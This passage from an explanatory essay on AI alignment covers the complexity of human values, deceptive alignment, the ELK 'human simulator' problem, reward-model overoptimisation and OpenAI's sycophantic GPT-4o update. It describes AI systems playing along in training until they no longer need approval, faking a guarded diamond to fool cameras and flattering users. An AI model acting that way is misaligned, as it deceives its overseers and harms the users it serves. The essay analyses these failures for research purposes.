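because one way to produce $V$ from scratch is to write out $W$ and then point to the right part of it. The small constant $c$ covers the instruction that joins the two steps. So a small $K(V \mid W)$ doesn't mean that human values are simple, only that the model already contains most of the information.

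Barnett claims, in effect, that $K(V \mid W)$ is now small. A forty-character call takes 320 bits at eight bits per character, compared with the 13,333 bits that Yudkowsky uses as a stand-in for all of human values. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1 percent of its capacity to at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, and a goal can refer to it without storing it again.

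All this assumes that $W$ contains $V$. If a model has learned only how people talk about their values, a short call to it will return what it learned about that talk, not $V$.

### Measurements on trained models

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to $K(V \mid W)$ for ordinary tasks. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task, either alone or with access to a model's parameters. As with the length of a safe wish, the paper could only set upper bounds on this length, by finding short programs that worked.

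The experiments used three language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about a third the length of Yudkowsky's stand-in, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts with a few worked examples, compressed with the model's help.

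The last gains required much longer programs. The smallest model's maths score kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. For versions that their developers had trained further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, though that further training had included data for the same maths and instruction tests.

These results support Barnett's point about size, because a few hundred bytes can be enough to get good performance from a model that already has the relevant knowledge. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test moral judgment. They also measured only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which one side of the 2024 thread thinks is the hard part.

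### Two arguments from complexity

A commenter in that thread suggested that the defenders and critics had different arguments in mind. Both arguments begin with the observation that people fail when they try to write down exactly what they want, which suggests that what they want is algorithmically complex. Both also assume that some process will give an AI its values and that people would like to influence that process.

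The *pointing argument*, as it could be called, is that complex values are hard to point at, so it is hard to direct the process towards them. Barnett has a good answer if a model's judgments are accurate enough, because calling the model is a simple way to point at those values.

The commenter's own version could be called the *chance argument*:

1. The process that gives an AI its values makes some values more likely than others.
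2. Nobody knows how to steer that process towards anything specific.
3. Without steering, the process probably makes a particular set of values less likely the more complex it is.
4. Human values are complex, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them.

None of these steps depends on human values being hard to point to, so a shorter description of them would not refute the argument. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to show that people can steer the process, or that the process doesn't penalise complexity in the way step 3 requires.

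### A score for the right genome

A story in the thread also illustrates the difference. Alice wants cow stem cells that will grow into meat in large vats. In her world, sequencing a genome costs $1 billion, so she can't choose cells by their genes. She can only grow a big batch from each cell line, see whether the result is good to eat, and check whether the line lasts a year without mutating beyond repair. Selecting cells this way gives her somewhat more meat-like tissue but also many cancer-like growths. She estimates that a suitable cell needs the right variants of about 500 genes.

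Bob tells Alice that a new paper contains a polygenic score, a formula that rates a genome by adding up the effects of many gene variants. He says the target is no longer complex, because a program can call the formula. Alice agrees that a random program typed into her computer is now far more likely to print the right genome. But her cells don't get their genomes from random programs, so having the formula on her computer doesn't change the odds that a cell has all 500 variants. Those odds are about 3 in $10^{151}$ if each variant has an even chance of turning up, independently of the others.

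One reader objected that the story describes the world of 2007, when people had no idea how to use a system's knowledge to direct its behaviour, and that several proposals now exist, including Herd's. Someone replied that this was off topic, because Barnett claimed that a short pointer stops the complexity of values from mattering. The reply is correct about Barnett's claim, but the objection still matters for whether the story resembles AI development.

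If sequencing became cheap, the formula would become useful to Alice. She could use it to score 1,000 cells, breed from the best one and repeat. Each round would supply at most about 10 bits of selection, so she would need at least 50 rounds to get 500 bits. Developers use reward models in a similar way, but more efficiently, because training calculates which way to adjust every parameter. However, a reward model rates an AI's answers, which correspond to the meat, not the genes. The equivalent of cheap sequencing would be a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its parameters.

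### Whether simpler values would be safer

Another commenter pointed out that the argument from chance works even for fairly simple goals. If a goal takes $N$ bits to specify and nobody can steer toward it, the chance of getting it is about $2^{-N}$. That is about one in a billion for a goal of only 30 bits. For a goal of 13,333 bits it is about one in $10^{4014}$, which is no worse in practice. Even crude proposals for safe goals are longer than 30 bits, since any goal that mentions humans has to specify what counts as a human.

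As a repair, the same commenter suggested that developers may have some control over an AI's goals, but not enough to determine them completely, and that a bias towards simplicity fills in the rest at random. Suppose they can reliably set 100 bits. A goal of 110 bits then has about a one in 1,000 chance, which several attempts might improve, while a goal of 13,333 bits still has almost no chance.

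The person who made the chance argument gave a different example of partial control. Some ways of doing research might make an AI more likely to be highly ambitious. An AI with human values would probably be ambitious too, so this might make human values about 1.4 times as likely (half a bit). An increase that small matters only if the goal is very simple.

So complexity affects the outcome mainly when developers have partial control over the AI's goals. With no control, they can't install any specific goal, and with full control, they can install a complex goal as easily as a simple one. The commenter who proposed the repair doubted that its premises are true of the real world, because developers get machines to compute very complex functions without much trouble. The commenter thought the main difficulty, if there was one, was getting such a function to serve as the AI's values. The person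 who made the chance argument agreed that this was the problem.

### Rival goals also become easier to point to

A commenter in the 2023 discussion accepts that a better world model makes human values easier to point to but denies that this helps, because it makes every other goal easier to point to as well. Suppose two goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, so the training data can't favour either one. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, then

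$$\frac{P(\text{wanted goal})}{P(\text{rival})} = 2^{\,K(\text{rival} \mid W) - K(\text{wanted} \mid W)}$$

The odds depend only on the difference between the two lengths. If the wanted goal takes 200 bits and the rival takes 150, the odds against the wanted goal are $2^{50}$ to 1, or about $10^{15}$ to 1. The table also uses invented numbers. It starts from a weak world model and shows three ways a better one might change the lengths.

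| World model | Wanted goal | Rival goal | Odds against the wanted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,000 bits | 1,950 bits | $2^{50}$ to 1 |
| Better, and both goals save the same number of bits | 200 bits | 150 bits | $2^{50}$ to 1 |
| Better, and both goals shrink in proportion | 200 bits | 195 bits | 32 to 1 |
| Better, and every concept is equally easy to point to | 50 bits | 50 bits | Even |

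The commenter claims only that the relative difficulty doesn't necessarily change. This shows that a small $K(V \mid W)$ isn't reassuring by itself, but not that the gap stays at 50 bits.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think the gap could be very small. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, a goal that amounts to "go for that" could be equally short for either. There might still be a gap if models stored simple concepts where they are easier to look up. In his example, pleasure is the 15th entry in an imaginary database and *wabi-sabi* is the 125,355th. Those positions can be written in about 4 and 17 bits, so under the halving rule the odds would favour pleasure by about 8,000 to 1.

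Carlsmith also estimates how large the gap could be. If a model had $2^{50}$ concepts, it could give each one its own 50-bit label. An efficient pointer to an average concept would then need at most 50 bits, so the gap would be no more than 50 bits even if the simplest rival needed almost none. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, which he considers a tiny advantage.

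But 50 bits is the same gap that gave odds of $10^{15}$ to 1. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about how training responds to simplicity. Under the halving rule, each extra bit halves the odds. In the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, training favors a simpler algorithm because it leaves parameters free for other work that earns reward, so saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter.

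The number of rivals also matters. An AI with almost any long-term goal can earn a perfect score by playing along until it no longer needs to, as the π-calculating AI did. If all $2^{50}$ concepts were equally easy to point to and one in a thousand could serve as such a goal, each wanted goal would still have about $10^{12}$ rivals. Carlsmith notes that if training strongly favoured simple goals and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training an AI to collect gold coins might produce one that wanted hydrogen. He is sceptical of this. If an AI more easily adopts goals that are prominent in training, that helps the goal the developers intended as well as some rivals.

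### Pointing to the wrong thing

An intended goal may need a longer pointer because several nearby things resemble it. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares an AI to a duckling that must learn to care about its mother. The simplest pointer is "whatever you see first", which fails if the duckling sees a person first. An AI could similarly learn to pursue whatever a certain computer encodes, or whatever the head of the company says. Training can correct a wrong pointer when the mistake shows up in a test, but each correction makes the path to the intended goal longer.

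Hubinger thinks an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals has an advantage in training. Its goals don't need to include a pointer to their intentions, because it can work out what they want whenever it has to act. As soon as it understands them better, it behaves better in training. An AI whose goals include a faulty pointer wouldn't correct it by learning more, just as a duckling attached to the first thing it saw stays attached after learning that this wasn't its mother.

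A similar difficulty arises in training an AI to answer questions honestly. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, compares two systems that share a world model and reason from it in the same way. The first translates its conclusions into ordinary language, while the second finds its conclusion about what a person would say and gives that as its answer. Suppose a woman is still inside a burning building, but everyone in the street thinks she is out because they have mistaken a neighbour for her. If someone asks whether she is out, the first system says no and the second says yes.

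Without a world model, the mimic is probably simpler than the honest system, because it can pass the question to its model of a person as a string of characters, while the honest system has to interpret the question. With a world model that includes people, the honest system may be able to reuse the model's representation of language, which could make it about as simple as the mimic. But if the world model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract what their words mean. And if it represents their language together with their errors, the simplest way to reuse that representation may copy the errors too, which would make the honest system another mimic.

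The post then proposes rules meant to remove the mimic's advantage. One rule requires the two kinds of answer to agree whenever the person understands the question. A system can easily satisfy this rule by modelling people who understand nothing, a problem the post calls "rocks for brains" and describes as basically fatal to the rule. More knowledge about people therefore makes the honest answer available, but not necessarily the easiest to select.

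The 2023 commenter conceded that the success of language models suggests pure prediction may be easier to point to than other goals, human values in particular. The commenter thought it might or might not be easier to point to than a goal that would lead an AI to play along. Carlsmith is unsure why predicting the next token should be importantly simpler than seeking reward. If the concession is right, developers could more safely build a system that only predicts people's judgments, which would help Barnett with his value function but wouldn't help developers get a second AI to care about that function.

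### Which kind of simplicity counts

Some critics reject Yudkowsky's use of complexity. One commenter in the 2024 thread argues that algorithmic complexity is "precisely analogous" to how hard something is to learn to predict, so Yudkowsky can't say that his essay on wishes was about complexity rather than prediction. The commenter is partly right. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes Ray Solomonoff's ideal learner from the 1960s, which prefers the shortest programs that fit its observations. If a 10,000-bit program produces the data, this learner's total extra loss on the logarithmic score can't exceed about 10,000 bits. This bound also limits how much there is to learn, whether the information ends up in beliefs or in goals. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore has to rest on the "bites back" argument about feedback.

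In real networks, a function's complexity is less closely tied to how hard it is to learn. *kh's Shortform* mentions a result about toy functions in which the difficulty of learning depends on the largest step between a function's parts. For example, if three inputs can each be 1 or −1, the formula $x_1x_2x_3$ is shorter than $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, but the longer one is easier by this measure because a network can pick up one input at a time. If goals work similarly, a complex set of values that training can build up in stages might be easier to instil than a simple one that has to be learned all at once.

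The critic of Yudkowsky's essay also doubts that human values are the hardest thing developers will try to teach. In the critic's model, specifying any AI complex enough to feign cooperation takes 10,000 bits. Training is safe as long as each thing developers ask for takes fewer bits than that, and fails once any one request takes more. Respecting ordinary moral limits might take 3,000 bits and inventing molecular nanotechnology 50,000. The nanotechnology request would then cause the failure, and simpler human values wouldn't prevent it. The model is crude, as the critic acknowledges, but it shows that someone could fear the same disaster without assuming anything about how complex human values are.

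Every claim about complexity depends on a prior, the weights a learner gives different possibilities before it sees any data. The commenter says the essay measures complexity with the prior of an evil genie that speaks English. That description is unfair to the Outcome Pump, but Yudkowsky doesn't say which prior a real AI would have. Program length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount. Theorists often ignore this amount, but Carlsmith isn't sure they can here. If it is a few hundred bits, switching languages could easily reverse a 50-bit gap between two programs.

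A prior can also penalise slow programs. An AI that plays along has to keep working out what its developers want, so Hubinger expects it to need more computation than one that simply wants the same thing. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* claims in its title that penalising both slowness and complexity probably disfavours deception. In the earlier example, the wanted goal took 200 bits and its rival 150. If the rival needed 60 extra units of computation and each counted as one bit, its total would be 210, and the odds would favour the wanted goal by about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger notes, though, that in machine learning speed has traditionally acted more as a hard limit than as a gradual penalty. A network with computation to spare might therefore face no penalty for using it.

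### How training chooses between goals

The relative argument holds only if training finds roughly the simplest system that fits the data, regardless of the route it takes. Hubinger says researchers don't understand very well which systems training tends to find, and cites evidence on both sides. In one study, copies of the language model BERT received the same further training but sometimes generalised very differently to new tasks. In another, a network learning arithmetic did badly for a long time and then settled on exactly the right method. A third found that training produces roughly the networks someone would get by drawing networks at random and keeping the ones that perform well. When he gave the talk, Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the route doesn't matter much.

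If the path of training affects which goals an AI ends up with, the order in which it learns things could matter more than how simple its goal is to describe, so understanding honesty early might help. Hubinger is less hopeful. He expects models to pick up crude goals early, and thinks making one of those goals long-term may be a smaller change than replacing it with a pointer to what the developers want.

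Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that researchers can estimate complexity relative to a trained model, but their experiments don't test how training leads a model to one goal rather than another. The experiments score a model's behavior, so two models with different goals and the same answers would get the same result. The measurements apply to harmful tasks as well as useful ones, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how much easier a released model makes an unsafe task. That fits the claim that a good world model makes many goals easier to specify, though they didn't measure the difference in complexity between a wanted goal and its alternatives.

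When two rules fit the training data equally well, experimenters can test which one a very simple network has learned. Hubinger describes training a network to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another, then swapping the colours. The network classifies by colour rather than shape. This test is easy and harmless. A similar test of whether an AI wants what its developers want or only pretends to would require putting it in a situation where it believed it no longer needed their approval, and a capable AI might recognise that the situation was staged.

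## What happens when an AI is trained for predicted approval

A homeowner hires a builder to deal with a damp patch on a bedroom wall. The builder could mend the leaking gutter outside or just paint over the stain. When the work finishes, the wall looks equally clean either way, and the homeowner approves based on what she can see. If she knew about the gutter, she would approve only of the repair, because paint doesn't stop water from getting into the wall.

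Developers train on approval because they can record it. Suppose they train an AI on a thousand jobs that homeowners can check completely, such as hanging doors. An AI that aims for approval and one that aims for what an informed homeowner would want will do the same thing and get the same score. They would act differently on the damp wall, but the training didn't include any damp walls. If developers add damp walls and homeowners judge the work by appearance, painting over the stain earns as much reward as mending the gutter.

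Barnett's value function has the same ambiguity. A model that learns from people's judgments of outcomes may learn how good the outcomes are, or only how good they look to those people.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI to explore the problem. The AI guards a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People can't follow the more complicated action sequences, but they can watch the predicted footage and rate how good it looks. Another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions with high predicted ratings.

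The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and people approve because the footage looks perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. The AI would then already contain the information people need, and the problem is how to extract it.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about the scene. Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. This training could produce either of two very different reporters, similar to the honest system and the mimic in the burning building example. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents, and the *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The table shows how each would answer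 "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| Scene | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crude photo of it over the lens | Yes | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer correctly in the first three scenes, so more scenes like these wouldn't distinguish them. Adding the fourth scene wouldn't help either, because the people who label it would say the diamond is there, which would reward the human simulator.

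Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already models what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer questions. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that a method might fail, but don't measure how often it would fail on real networks.

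### Learning people's mistakes

If people label some scenes wrongly, the two reporters no longer get the same score. The human simulator scores higher because it predicts the wrong labels too.

Point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* applies this to human feedback in general. It describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the theory that best predicts their answers has to include those mistakes. A system that learns the answers faithfully therefore learns an inaccurate account of what people prefer.

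The human simulator predicts labels better than the direct translator only if people's errors are regular. Suppose people supply 10,000 yes-or-no labels and get 5 percent of them wrong. If the errors are random, neither reporter can predict which labels are wrong, so they do equally well. If every error has the same visible cause, such as poor lighting, the human simulator can predict all 10,000 labels. The direct translator can allow for a 5 percent chance of error but can't predict which labels are wrong, so its logarithmic score is worse by about 0.29 bit per label, or about 2,860 bits in all. A learner that weighs accuracy against program length, bit for bit, would then select the simulator unless its program was at least 2,860 bits longer than the translator's.

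More careful labelling shrinks this advantage. It falls to about 114 bits with ten wrong labels in 10,000. If no labels are wrong, it disappears, and the outcome depends on which reporter the network learns more easily.

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach the AI what a strawberry is, one person places objects in front of its webcam, and a second person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each label comes from a chain of events: a strawberry is there, she sees it, she judges that it is a strawberry, and she presses the button.

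She wants the AI to learn about the start of this chain, but events nearer the end predict the labels better. If she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, no theory about strawberries can explain the label, but a theory about what presses the button can. Experiments would mislead the AI in the same way. If it made a realistic plastic strawberry to find out whether those count, she would press the button.

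Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might start pursuing predicted approval late, when it has long understood strawberries and comes to understand the person judging it as well. Language models don't seem to fit that sequence, since they learn about fruit and human error from the same text. The concept of predicted approval is therefore available to them early, but researchers can also test whether a model is pursuing it while the model is still weak.

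The argument establishes that the button is the best thing to predict, but not that an AI trained on these labels will want the button pressed. Since *AGI Ruin* also lists the inner alignment gap as a problem, point 20 is best read as the conditional claim that even if training instilled the exact goal of getting high ratings, the result would be disastrous.

### Attempts to favour the truthful reporter

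Labels from someone who knows more than the observer can distinguish the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who runs the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

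But a reporter could also pass by imitating a tireless person who checks all hundred. It would fail only when the AI exploited something no human understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors. No human operator could have included such a case in the training data.

A more speculative proposal is to search for the model of the world that best predicts the footage and have people use it to label scenes, so that they know as much as the AI. However, the model may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. People can still find the diamond if the model records what is at every point in space, since they can check each point. But if it describes the world in terms that nobody recognises, they could predict the footage perfectly and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

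Other proposals keep the labels unchanged and penalise the human simulator directly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what happened. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by adding random variation to its answers.

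Another entrant wanted to make the reporter "mind-blind", unable to represent what a person would think. Yudkowsky had already described a difficulty with such prohibitions in 2016. An AI forbidden to model a person could instead develop an elaborate theory of what strawberries look like that covers exactly the objects that would fool that person. He still thought machine learning might solve the problem. He suggested that the AI could stay close to approved examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket, or ask people in words which of two meanings they intended. Language models have made asking people far more practical since then, but it works only if the AI describes the alternatives accurately.

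### How far developers can push a learned score

A real reward model adds its own errors to those of the raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise against such a model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the large model rated them.

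The simplest method is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. This shifts the answers away from what the language model would normally write, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the average true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and zero is the starting model's average. The reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at $d = a/b$. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, which are invented for illustration.

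| $d$ | Divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 0 |

With these values, nobody could reach the peak by sampling. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where $d$ is about 3.2. But their weaker reward models had less favourable values, and for those the true reward declined within the range they tested. They chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

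Random errors can't easily explain the fall. If a score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores still raises the true reward on average, though by less than the score rises. If the noise varies as much as the reward, the true reward rises half as much as the score. For the true reward to fall, the reward model probably has systematic errors, so that choosing higher scores favours worse answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps favouring length when it no longer helps.

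Under reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula became $d(a - b \ln d)$. Penalising divergence from the starting model, as developers commonly do, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

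Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't give a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

Allowing more divergence helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. Beyond that, the reward model doesn't contain enough information to guide the search, and the answers may get worse.

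In a test of the dependence on $M$, a 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the human raters. It supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest model, the square-root formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain. A plain logarithm of $M$ explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish steeply, since a formula proportional to $M$ explained only 57 percent of the variation.

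If the square-root rule held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 500 times as many would raise the gain by only about 40 percent, and doubling the gain would take about 130 billion comparisons. Collecting more ratings therefore seems unlikely to be enough to make a value function safe for a powerful optimiser. The outlook is better for modest optimisation, since most of the gain comes early.

These experiments measure how far optimised answers drift from the labels, without using people as the standard. They would therefore show no problem if a reward model perfectly reproduced its raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues say the gap between the labels and what people intend is a separate source of over-optimisation, which their method can't capture. As an example, they cite an earlier robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

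### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One commercial example is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew. The update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge answers instead of improving the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

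The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total score as long as feedback gets less than about 43 percent of the weight. If that weight starts at 30 percent and either of two changes would raise it to 40, each change looks harmless on its own. Together they raise it to 50 percent, and training then favors the flattering answer.

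Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is limited evidence that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them. OpenAI published no figures and didn't measure whether users came to harm. It also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Its account does show a conflict between users' quick reactions and the company's considered view of how the model should behave. Training and testing gave too much weight to the quick reactions, and the measures that developers relied on didn't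 reveal the mistake.

In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, so giving it more weight won't help when people never find out that the advice was bad, as could happen if the homeowner sold the house before the damp came back.

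### Giving the raters more help

Developers don't have to rely on casual approval. They can have experts judge the AI's work, give them more time, and use other AI systems to point out what the experts have missed. The homeowner, for example, would not approve of the paint if a surveyor tested the wall first.

The GPT-4o episode gives this reply some support, since experienced testers noticed something that ordinary users' ratings didn't show. But the testers did this by spending time with the model and judging how it felt, so their success is evidence for skill and attention more than for AI assistance. The labelling example also partly supports the reply, because reducing the errors from 5 percent to 0.1 percent removed 96 percent of the human simulator's advantage, though it never gave the truthful reporter an advantage.

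Fresh judgments should also help with the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by $b\,d \ln k$. With $b = 0.1$, $d = 5$ and ten rounds, the gain is about 1.15. They assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they hadn't tested either assumption over several rounds. New labels from the same people would also repeat those people's consistent mistakes.

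Iterated amplification, which Barnett mentioned to Yudkowsky, is a way of assisting raters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that this method would not solve the vault problem in the worst case, even if it worked as intended. Christiano and colleagues imagine honest AI assistants that help people do science faster and explain the results to them. People would then understand many more of the vault's weaknesses and could correctly label scenes that had fooled them before.

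Their objection is that assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might need far more computing power than the predictor did. The predictor learns by adjusting its parameters until its predictions improve, and nobody has to understand what it has learned. The assistants, however, have to produce knowledge that people can follow. A network that predicts how a protein folds may take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why it folds that way. In that case, if the assistants had only about as much computing power as the predictor, the predictor would still have learned things that people and their assistants didn't know. A reporter that imitated well-assisted people would then say the diamond was safe whenever a theft depended on one of those things.

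Many mistakes that people make now, including approving of flattery, don't depend on science that nobody understands, so assisted raters could still correct them by providing better labels. Rejecting every plan that assisted reviewers can't follow would be safer still, but Christiano and colleagues worry that the plans it rules out may be very effective, which would give someone else a strong incentive to use them.

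## Whether current models act on the intentions they understand

Some early language models tended to write rhyming poems even when users asked for poems that didn't rhyme, though the models may well have understood the request. A commenter who mentions this in the 2024 thread on Yudkowsky's essay treats it as an exception, because models trained to follow instructions mostly do what people mean.

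Yudkowsky could accept that as a description of how the models behave. He and his critics disagree about what produces the behaviour and whether it will last as models become more capable.

### What "only predicting" could mean

In the 2023 discussion, Alex Turner asked why anyone thought GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. He often heard people dismiss practical alignment work because it didn't make an AI care about anything, and he wanted to know what evidence they had about a model's inner workings. The best argument he could make for their view was that training's logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities, which look like beliefs. But Turner thought a network could also score well through something closer to choosing, or to wanting to finish a task.

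Pessimists can't easily reject this point, because they rely on it themselves. Bensinger uses the example of a π-calculating AI to show that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal an AI's goal. If that is right, a model's training score also can't show that it has no goals.

Another participant doubted that anything in the models of 2023 could be called motivation. If someone asks a model for the recipe for a dangerous chemical, its answer might begin with either "Sorry" or "Here". That first word largely determines the rest of the answer, so the computation that chooses it has to fit into a single pass through the network, along with everything needed to understand the question. A person would wonder who was asking and why, weigh the consequences, and perhaps reconsider before sending the answer.

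This argument is weaker against newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since they can reconsider along the way. It also sets a stricter standard than the dispute requires. Agent B blew up the building without reconsidering. To do that, it needed only something that ranked outcomes and controlled its actions.

The same participant mentions the possibility that a language model's predictions and motivations are too intertwined to separate. A chat model outputs only next-token probabilities, but training on human feedback changes what they represent. This training can almost eliminate an answer that some raters prefer, so the probabilities no longer forecast what people would write or choose and are better described as a policy. It is therefore false that such a model is "only predicting", though this doesn't explain why it follows its policy.

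A commenter who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook argues instead that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem was always to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. A robustly caring AI would not also care about something else, such as accurate prediction. Its concern would generalise correctly, without turning into a search for approval, and would survive much stronger optimisation, for instance when the model works on its own for a long time. The commenter would become more hopeful if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) without separate input or output filters. An advantage of this position is that researchers can test parts of it without first agreeing on what caring is.

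### The alien actress

Zack M. Davis's 2023 dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* is about how far good behaviour generalises. Simplicia, the optimist, tells GPT-4 that she needs to shut it down to adjust its goals, and shows that it agrees. Doomimir, the pessimist, calls this roleplay, because the model would claim to be a cat if given different instructions. He imagines people who capture an alien and force her to act in a play. She can learn an obedient character's lines perfectly, but the director can't tell from the script whether she plans to rebel after the show.

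Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before she learned any lines, whereas training a neural network is a kind of curve-fitting. She is surprised by how sensibly the fitted curve behaves between the examples. She mentions a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. There are 3,481 such sums, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. The network trained on 80 percent of them, which left about $10^{1232}$ ways to fill in the other 696 answers. It still learned a genuine method of addition and got the remaining sums right.

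This is a good reply to anyone who argues that training will almost certainly find a bad goal because there are so many possible goals. It is less reassuring about an AI that might gain power over its developers. Researchers could check the network on the remaining sums because they knew the answers and a mistake would have done no harm.

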